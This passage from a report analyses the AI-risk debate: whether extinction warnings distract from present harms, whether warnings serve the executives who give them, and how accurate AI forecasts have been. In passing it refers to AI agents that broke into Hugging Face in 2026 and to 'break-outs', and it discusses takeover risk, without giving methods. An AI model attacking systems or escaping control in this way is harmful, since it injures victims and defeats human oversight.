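This criticism is a little harsh, since the signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, makes the narrower criticism that misinformation, safety and effects on work are all risks, but not in the way the letter implies.

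Gebru and her colleagues also objected to how the signatories wrote about "powerful digital minds" and a society that must adapt to what AI will do to it. They thought this language leads people to trust a chatbot's output too readily and to blame the machine for its makers' decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the worry about trust. It describes how people credit even simple programs with understanding, and suggests that knowing a chatbot is a computer may not stop them from treating it as a mind.

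But people can warn about loss of control without mentioning minds. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues the goals people set for it with some independence but has no human-like motives or moral responsibility. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 fit that description, and someone can fear them and still hold OpenAI responsible for what they did.

In their reply, Gebru and her colleagues proposed more modest remedies than a halt. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media clearly, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from Data & Society, another research institute, proposed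 starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles the White House had published in October 2022, and backing them with real enforcement powers.

### From faulty software to obedient software

*Nature*'s editors made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes the passage in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) in order to attack it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors mainly objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged nations to race to build one, and that it let a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion of risk.

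Writing in Scientific American the same year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms they considered more urgent, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. An article from the Oxford Internet Institute added environmental damage. It estimates that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, though nobody can be sure of the full effect because companies do not publish the necessary figures.

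The worry is older than ChatGPT, and it arises partly because disasters make good stories. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

Similar articles followed the warnings of September 2026. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argued that offering people a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), people who overstate AI's abilities have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. The charge of overstatement is now weaker in one respect, because models can do things that many critics dismissed as hype in 2023. It still applies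 in hospitals, where a model that can prove theorems may give a confident wrong answer to a nurse who cannot check it.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* makes the most difficult point for people mainly concerned with alignment. Its example is the AI tool Lavender. In 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army used Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, used other software to track when those people had gone home, and bombed many of them there at night with their families. If his account is right, the software did what its users wanted, so better alignment would not have saved anyone.

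Some people who start from present harms do not accept that these compete with future ones. The Nation also published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which argues that the summer's break-ins by AI agents were a reason both to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The break-ins had real victims, so they count as present harms, and they are also the best evidence so far for the older fear of losing control of AI.

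### What counts as a distraction

The distraction argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that individuals who read about extinction will worry less about biased software. The second is that institutions such as foundations, universities and regulators will move money, expertise and time from present harms to future ones. Either claim could be true without the other, since a regulator may change its agenda while the public's worries stay the same.

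Critics would have to show that warnings about extinction reduce the number of articles about present harms, not just their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. After a wave of warnings it publishes 200, 80 of them about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the number has risen from 90 to 120. In general, if the share about extinction rises from *s* to *t*, present harms lose coverage only if the total grows by a factor of less than (1 − *s*) / (1 − *t*), which is 1.5 in this example.

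If total attention to AI can grow, a larger share for extinction risk does not necessarily mean that present harms receive less. Newspapers can print more articles, and people can worry about more things. A two-day summit or a small team of civil servants has much less room to add topics, so the critics' case is stronger there.

### Three experiments on individual concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 and published a plan for each. The experiments had 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment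 had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

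Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for Hoes and Gilardi's many comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

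| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
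| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause it. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

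One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample, the effect disappeared. The *p*-value reported for the repeat implies a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the first is unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Overall, the results show no consistent sign of distraction, which is a weaker finding than the article's title suggests.

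The experiments' design also has limits. Each participant read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, which poorly represents months of exposure to news about doom. The main results come from separate ratings, so participants could express more concern about one danger without expressing less about another. The control group read nothing, so some of the extra concern could come from reading any bad news about AI. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that their first question about capability mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if existential risks could end humanity, so the scale may not have measured the size of a harm very well.

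None of these faults suggests that distraction is common among readers. The evidence is good enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that a warning about extinction makes the public forget about bias or lost jobs. But it has little bearing on institutions, because the participants were members of an online survey panel who weren't dividing budgets or drafting laws.

### Money, expertise and regulators' time

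The evidence on institutions is much weaker. In late 2023 Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, compared the attention and funding for present harms before and after that spring's wave of warnings. He said he was closer to the people who worry about extinction. He found no general decline. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" had increased, and several prominent critics of AI companies were gaining Twitter followers faster than before.

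Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for other subjects. When this interest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 of a standard deviation, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased software, rose by the same amount. For most subjects he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The method assumes that no omitted factor was driving several kinds of search at once, which he admitted was not true.

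His figures on grants are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the same organisation $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Gebru's institute also received a larger annual sum than before. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

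These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they do not show what the organisations would have received without the warnings. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI, so work on present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without them. Foundations also often take months to decide, so a change of priorities might not have appeared by the end of the year. The figures are now three years old.

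Swoboda and colleagues used Grunewald's comparison when they formally set out the distraction argument and tested its premises. They identified four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, and asked whether each one existed, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

The first supposed effect is hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this better than warnings did. The second is that technology executives dominate policy debates. They replied that executives have done so in many industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. The third is that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. They found little evidence of this, and pointed out that Google hurriedly withdrew an image generator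 in 2024 when it produced historically inaccurate pictures. The fourth is that politicians write laws for future systems and neglect present ones. In reply, they cited California, where the governor signed bills about deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

This analysis is useful because it requires critics to explain how the distraction would happen. But its evidence is mostly individual examples, such as one state's governor or one company's embarrassment, which cannot settle a claim about a whole field. Swoboda and colleagues have good reason to say that nobody has demonstrated the causal link, but it could still exist, and they accept that some distraction may occur.

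Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that two prominent international efforts to govern AI, the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, gave too much weight to speculative catastrophes. They call the result a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers document and those governments discuss. To help close it, they reviewed 167 papers on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They sorted their findings into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural world.

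Their review shows how much academic work on these harms existed by the autumn of 2023. It is less direct evidence of a gap, because they did not count what officials at the two gatherings discussed. The review covers anticipated harms as well as observed ones, and many of the papers were preprints that no journal had yet reviewed. Researchers studied bias and discrimination far more than subjects such as overdependence on AI, so some present harms are more visible than others.

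Grunewald, an unexpected source of support for the complaint, noted that three of the British summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger, while one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues defend this division of labour by comparing it to climate summits, where delegates discuss global warming and leave local air pollution to others.

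That defence works better for some harms than for others. A city can regulate how its own police use face recognition, but it can do little about the mines that supply metals for computer chips or about data workers in another country. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues treat these global supply chains as part of the problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* goes further and suggests that the usual choice between existential and immediate harms suits wealthy countries and does not adequately describe the dangers to the global South. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which did damage even before language models existed.

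According to the same article, a committee of the British House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. The evidence supports a limited version of the claim about institutions. Existential risk did dominate one important summit, but nobody has shown that work on present harms lost money. As for expertise, there appears to be no good count of how many researchers or officials have moved from one subject to the other, and no good evidence of what they would have done otherwise.

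### One agenda for both

Huw Price, who had helped run two Cambridge research centres on such questions, thought the editors of *Nature* had made an elementary mistake about risk. He argued that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at closer to one in 100.

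For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people still means an average of 800 deaths. Nobody who dismisses the danger can claim to be that sure. Price argues that the editors of *Nature* had no body of expertise to justify calling leading scientists' concerns fearmongering. He accepts that tiny probabilities could be used to forbid almost anything, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

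This is a strong answer to people who want to drop the subject of extinction, but a weak one to Gebru and her colleagues, because a danger can deserve serious attention without taking up most of the agenda. Price wants the same community to work on short-term and long-term risks, and does not ask for extinction to get most of the attention. His reasons are that both kinds of risk need competent regulation and that decisions made now may limit later choices.

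Others see the two sets of concerns as connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can worsen other existential risks. If misinformation destroys trust in health officials, for example, a country will cope less well with an engineered pandemic. The paper does not estimate how likely such mechanisms are. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan similarly argue that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, belonged to a working group whose members agreed that present harms and uncertain future ones both deserve urgent attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says the public debate should not be "either-or".

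Some measures would serve both causes. Independent inspectors, published accident reports and legal liability for developers would help people harmed by automated systems, as well as anyone trying to find out whether a new model is safe. Gebru and her colleagues supported the pause letter's proposal to mark synthetic media so that people can recognise it.

In other cases, people have to choose between reducing present harms and preventing future ones. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing prejudice from training data, which may improve fairness a lot without helping to prevent an AI takeover. Similarly, a law that applies only to the largest models will not cover a small program that screens job applicants, and a law about how employers and the police use AI will not stop a company from training a more dangerous system. Grunewald concluded that arguing about distraction was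 not very useful, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would soon agree on how to divide their efforts. That is mostly right, though they would also have to agree on how much good another official or another million dollars could do against each risk.

The sharpest conflict is over secrecy. Gebru and her colleagues want companies to disclose how they build their models, while Paul Christiano wants companies to protect that information from theft. Giving independent inspectors confidential access would partly meet both demands, but the artists and workers Gebru wanted to include in the discussion still could not see how companies had used their work.

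## The charge that warnings serve those who give them

Many people who prioritize AI's present harms also suspect that predictions of catastrophe are good for business. Business Today pointed out that when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The crude form of the charge is that executives say things they do not believe. The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler charge in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026). He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. If he is right, proof that a speaker is sincere answers the crude charge but not his.

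### How a warning could pay

A warning about AI can also advertise it, because a machine that might overpower humanity must be extraordinarily capable. Ball thinks the optimists and the doomsayers are harder to tell apart than they look, since both advertise AI's power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Axios editor Scott Rosenberg, who called the shared belief in AI's gigantic power a "self-serving view" that puts its holders' work at the centre of the universe. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic talk adds to the hype the industry needs to attract capital.

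*The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, extends the charge to vocabulary, arguing that calling programs "agents" that send "messages" makes them sound more capable than they are. It also claims that the 2023 pause letter implicitly asked governments to stay out of the way, but the letter called for a government moratorium.

The theory that warnings are advertising explains why a company would exaggerate AI's power better than it explains why the company would mention extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen praises AI's power as extravagantly as the companies that give warnings, but he promises a utopia. An executive who only wanted hype could make the same promise without frightening customers and lawmakers.

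A second way to profit is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and then control its form, which would let them "prevent competition". Yann LeCun said, in remarks quoted by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

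Regulation can favor large companies because fixed costs take a smaller share of their revenue. If safety tests and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion loses 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million loses half. But lawmakers can exempt small developers, and a rule that applies only to the largest models puts its costs on the companies accused of wanting it. A large company may also prefer weak rules that prevent strict ones. Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, which leaked. In *AI #191*, Zvi describes it as similar to a bill called the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. If that description is right, a wish for light regulation explains the draft better than a plan to burden rivals with compliance costs.

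A warning can also present a company as the responsible builder of AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was developing AI safely, and Anthropic has used its reputation for safety ever since. That reputation attracts staff. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because it was known for taking safety more seriously. He resigned four months later and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A company that recruits people who are afraid of AI therefore also hires employees who may denounce the company.

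### One listing and one postponement

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, ten weeks after Amodei's essay. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the offering and a private sale raised more than $107 billion, and the shares, priced at $83, ended their first day 17% higher. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined holding at about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Together they sold a little over 23 million shares for about $1.9 billion, just over 1% of what they owned, so nearly all of their fortune still depends on the share price.

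These sums give Amodei an enormous interest in how investors see Anthropic, but they do not show that his warning raised its value. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, then cut their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances. They cut them again when technology shares fell in November. All of these investors had heard the warnings by October, and they lowered their estimates because of the company's finances and the fall in the market.

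Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than anyone can oversee it. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic's executives privately fear. But it does show that Anthropic told investors much the same thing it told the public.

OpenAI's behavior is hard for the critics to explain. After Amodei's essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it was an "ill-advised moment". If he were using fear to sell shares, he would be unlikely to delay the sale. He may have had other reasons to wait, since investors were nervous about AI companies' debts. OpenAI also went on raising money privately, and by November it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round.

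### Share prices on 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and stock markets first reacted on Monday. The closing figures for Nvidia, AMD and Micron in the table come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the rises that morning among companies that buy chips. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reports the early fall in SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business.

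| Company | Link to AI | Change | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | −3.3% | Close |
| AMD | Sells chips | −4% | Close |
| Micron | Sells memory chips | About −5% | Close |
| SoftBank | Owns part of OpenAI | −11% | Tokyo trading |
| SpaceX | Develops models | −2.5% | Early trading |
| Alphabet | Develops models, buys chips | Almost +2% | Late morning |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, sells AI services | +1.6% | Late morning |
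| Meta | Develops models, buys chips | About +1.4% | Late morning |

Share prices moved a good deal during the day. The Straits Times reported Meta down by more than 1.4% in early trading, and Roytburg later found it up by about as much. An index fund of Nasdaq shares closed only 0.5% lower. Investors were also worried that Monday about oil, which had passed $108 a barrel, and about the interest rate on ten-year American government debt, which had reached 5%.

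A slowdown would affect buyers of chips differently from sellers. Luria explained to Roytburg that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. The same reasoning applies in part to Anthropic and OpenAI, which under a joint slowdown could spend less on training new models while current ones kept earning money. Critics who call the warnings hype overlook this commercial motive. But the analyst Dan Ives pointed out that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up.

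Luria also doubted that any slowdown was happening, since neither company had announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. His doubt makes the charge more serious, because an executive who calls for a slowdown that never comes gets credit for caution without giving anything up.

### What the speakers stood to gain or lose

The charge is hardest to apply to academics with no product to sell. Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote. O'Connell met his first prophets of doom about a decade before his article, when AI was still an abstract notion to most people, so their belief cannot have started as marketing for today's chatbots. Academics can still gain attention, grants and book sales from a frightening prediction, but these rewards are much smaller than a founder's, and a famous professor can usually get them in other ways.

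In 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They approached the first hundred people on the list and interviewed those who agreed to talk. Relatively few were worried that AI would soon threaten humanity. Many were more concerned about how fast OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were competing, and few expected the six-month pause to happen. This counts against the idea that the signatories were promoting a story about godlike machines. It also means that a signature on the letter is weak evidence of a fear of extinction. The interviews are limited because the participants volunteered and described their own motives, and because early signatories may differ from later ones.

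Employees who resign can lose a great deal. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months short of the six that staff had to stay before they could keep any of their shares. His would have become his in early November, about two weeks before the company went public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said.

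Coxon kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI, however, so he could still profit if the industry prospered. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he had not given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, and agreed that it was "blood money". NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* adds that he has not said how many shares he holds and that he was no longer sure he had been right to quit. The blogger Zvi reported soon afterwards in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

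Some employees gave equally grim warnings without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% unless governments regulated or the companies slowed down together. A belief that AI is dangerous makes both men's jobs more important, but neither could expect his employer to welcome the publicity.

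Among those who warn about AI, executives who are also building it have the most to gain and have given up the least. Amodei committed Anthropic only to letting in outside evaluators. The risk of being the only company to slow down may well justify committing to no more than that, but an executive who cared only about money would give the same reason, so Amodei's conduct is weak evidence of his motives.

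Elon Musk's record is the most complicated. He incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter, and announced the company publicly in July. A six-month pause would have held back OpenAI and given a newcomer time to catch up. But that motive cannot explain why he called AI the biggest existential threat in 2014, before he had helped found any AI company. His actions fit a man who fears AI and would rather build it himself than leave it to others. In September 2026 he said "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* notes that he announced no change at his own companies, and that he predicted the next day that SpaceX would put AI servers into orbit within a year.

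### Why a motive does not settle the matter

Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, argue that the bosses of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. The two ideas are compatible. A man who sells burglar alarms profits when his neighbours are afraid, whether there are many burglars or few.

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should change a listener's mind. For example, a listener might think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A scientist with nothing to sell might issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Her warning should multiply the listener's odds by 60/20, or 3, which raises the probability to 25%. An executive who profits from warnings might issue one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the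 time if it were not. His warning should multiply the odds by only 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the probability to about 11%.

These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. A strong motive to warn can make a warning nearly useless as evidence, and the listener should then return to what she believed before she heard it. The warning would be evidence of safety only if it were more likely when there is no danger than when there is, and a desire for profit alone does not make it more likely in that case.

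The public should discount a warning for the speaker's motives most heavily when it has only the speaker's word to rely on. Anthropic's estimate of how much research its own model leads deserves more suspicion than METR's count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An argument that anyone can check, such as Good's about machines that design better machines, needs no discount for motive.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, claiming that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This is plausible for predictions about society, since engineers have no special training in making them and may share their colleagues' enthusiasms. But it is a poor rule for judging reports of what unreleased models do in tests, because often only insiders have seen those tests.

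Suspicion about motives can also result from the disagreement it is supposed to settle. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that people differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that this affects whether they think those who warn about it are acting in good faith. They list whether companies benefit from talk of existential risk among the matters still in dispute. A critic who finds the danger absurd will naturally look for a hidden reason why anyone would mention it. If she then treats that reason as further proof that the danger is absurd, she is mistaking her original doubt for new evidence.

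### People who profit from calm

The same test applies to those who say there is little to fear. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, dismissed the doomsday scenarios as unfounded. His company's revenue had grown from about $130 billion to $216 billion in a year, largely because AI developers were buying its chips. Investors' reaction on 14 September showed how they thought a slowdown would affect the company. Huang had at least as strong a motive to reassure the public as Amodei had to alarm it. Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic that autumn, so companies can't be neatly divided into those that gain from fear and those that gain from calm.

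Politicians may gain power from the stance they take on AI warnings. President Trump called the opposition to AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", so warnings about AI were an obstacle to a race with China that he wanted to lead. Vice President J.D. Vance had earlier said that nobody would win the future by worrying about safety. David Sacks, who co-chaired Trump's council of science advisers, argued that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down without asking the government to step in. His challenge to the companies' sincerity is reasonable, but it leaves out the rivals who would carry on if those companies slowed down.

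LeCun's opinions also match his interests. While he was at Meta, the company released models for others to download and adapt, and strict licensing would have made that difficult. He now runs a company whose prospects improve if investors decide that language models are a dead end. Critics in the press can have a stake too. O'Connell discloses that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors whose books it used.

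None of this makes Huang or LeCun wrong, any more than Amodei's shares make him wrong. People without a company to protect also disagree. Stuart Russell thinks the danger of losing control of AI is real, while Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan think he exaggerates it.

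## How well anyone can tell when the danger will come

People with no commercial interest in AI still disagree about when to warn the public, and much of their disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 will want different things done this year from someone who expects it in 2090. Both rely on a forecast, and past forecasts about AI can be compared with what happened.

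### Dates that passed and dismissals that failed

Elon Musk has named more dates than most. In 2014 he allowed ten years for something "seriously dangerous" to happen, and that period ended in November 2024. The attack on Hugging Face came twenty months later, and nobody can say whether it would have counted, because he did not explain what he meant by the phrase. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. By July 2025 the best models still failed at many tasks that office workers do every day.

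Earlier writers also set deadlines that passed. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive by 2000. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards, though he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030. The American historian Henry Adams made his prediction before anyone had built a computer. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he extrapolated from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

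The dismissals have been no more accurate. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, author of one of the best Go programs, guessed another ten years, and it took two. Andrew Ng's talk of centuries also looks less plausible now. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By early 2023 ChatGPT could answer a question about this correctly.

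Anyone can select predictions that embarrass either side. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reduced this problem in 2012 by analysing 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs. This suggests that many people chose an interval that felt right rather than calculating one.

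Forecasting contests give better evidence because the organisers record every answer before anyone knows the result. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on four tests by the following June. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13%, but it was 50%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool AI programs.

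The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how accurate predictions are, ran a larger contest in 2022. The entrants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on questions about politics and economics. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025.

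Even careful forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve in the short term, while people who predicted danger by a fixed date have tended to set it too early. Both can happen because a model that solves olympiad problems is not necessarily able to escape control or inclined to try.

### Why Hinton and Bengio shortened their forecasts

Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Two days after the interview appeared, he wrote that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. That range runs from 2028 to 2043.

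He explained the change to *MIT Technology Review* by comparing models with brains. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. He concluded that the method developers use to train neural networks might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model can also each learn something different and then share it by copying numbers, whereas a human teacher has to explain things to each new class.

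In 2015, Ng had drawn the opposite conclusion from the amount of text that translation programs needed. Models store a great deal of information in each connection but learn little from each example, and neither fact is enough to predict when the danger will come.

Yoshua Bengio told the United States Senate in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was several decades to a century away, but now thought it might take a few years to a couple of decades. The possibility of five years especially worried him because scientists and regulators would probably need longer to prepare. He had known the arguments about risk for years, and that August he wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work might do harm. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a later TED talk in which he gave a similar timeline.

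Neither man had an obvious reason to want this conclusion, which cast doubt on his life's work. Their surprise is good evidence that language models improved faster than leading specialists expected. But if one generation of products can move an expert's forecast by decades, the earlier forecast rested on thin evidence, and the new one may too. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed reasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

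### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about these matters four times. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption, according to the instructions thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. The table gives the year when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

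| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing every task | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the last of these surveys in September 2026, almost two years after respondents answered it. Their answers therefore came before the break-outs of 2026 and the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the 50% date went from 45 years away to 18 years away in eight years. (Portfolio gives 2059, not 2060, for the 2022 survey.)

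AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly the same in each round, which makes the trend more believable. A 2019 survey by another team changed too much of the wording for a direct comparison, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). However, different researchers answered in each AI Impacts round, and in 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues, up from two.

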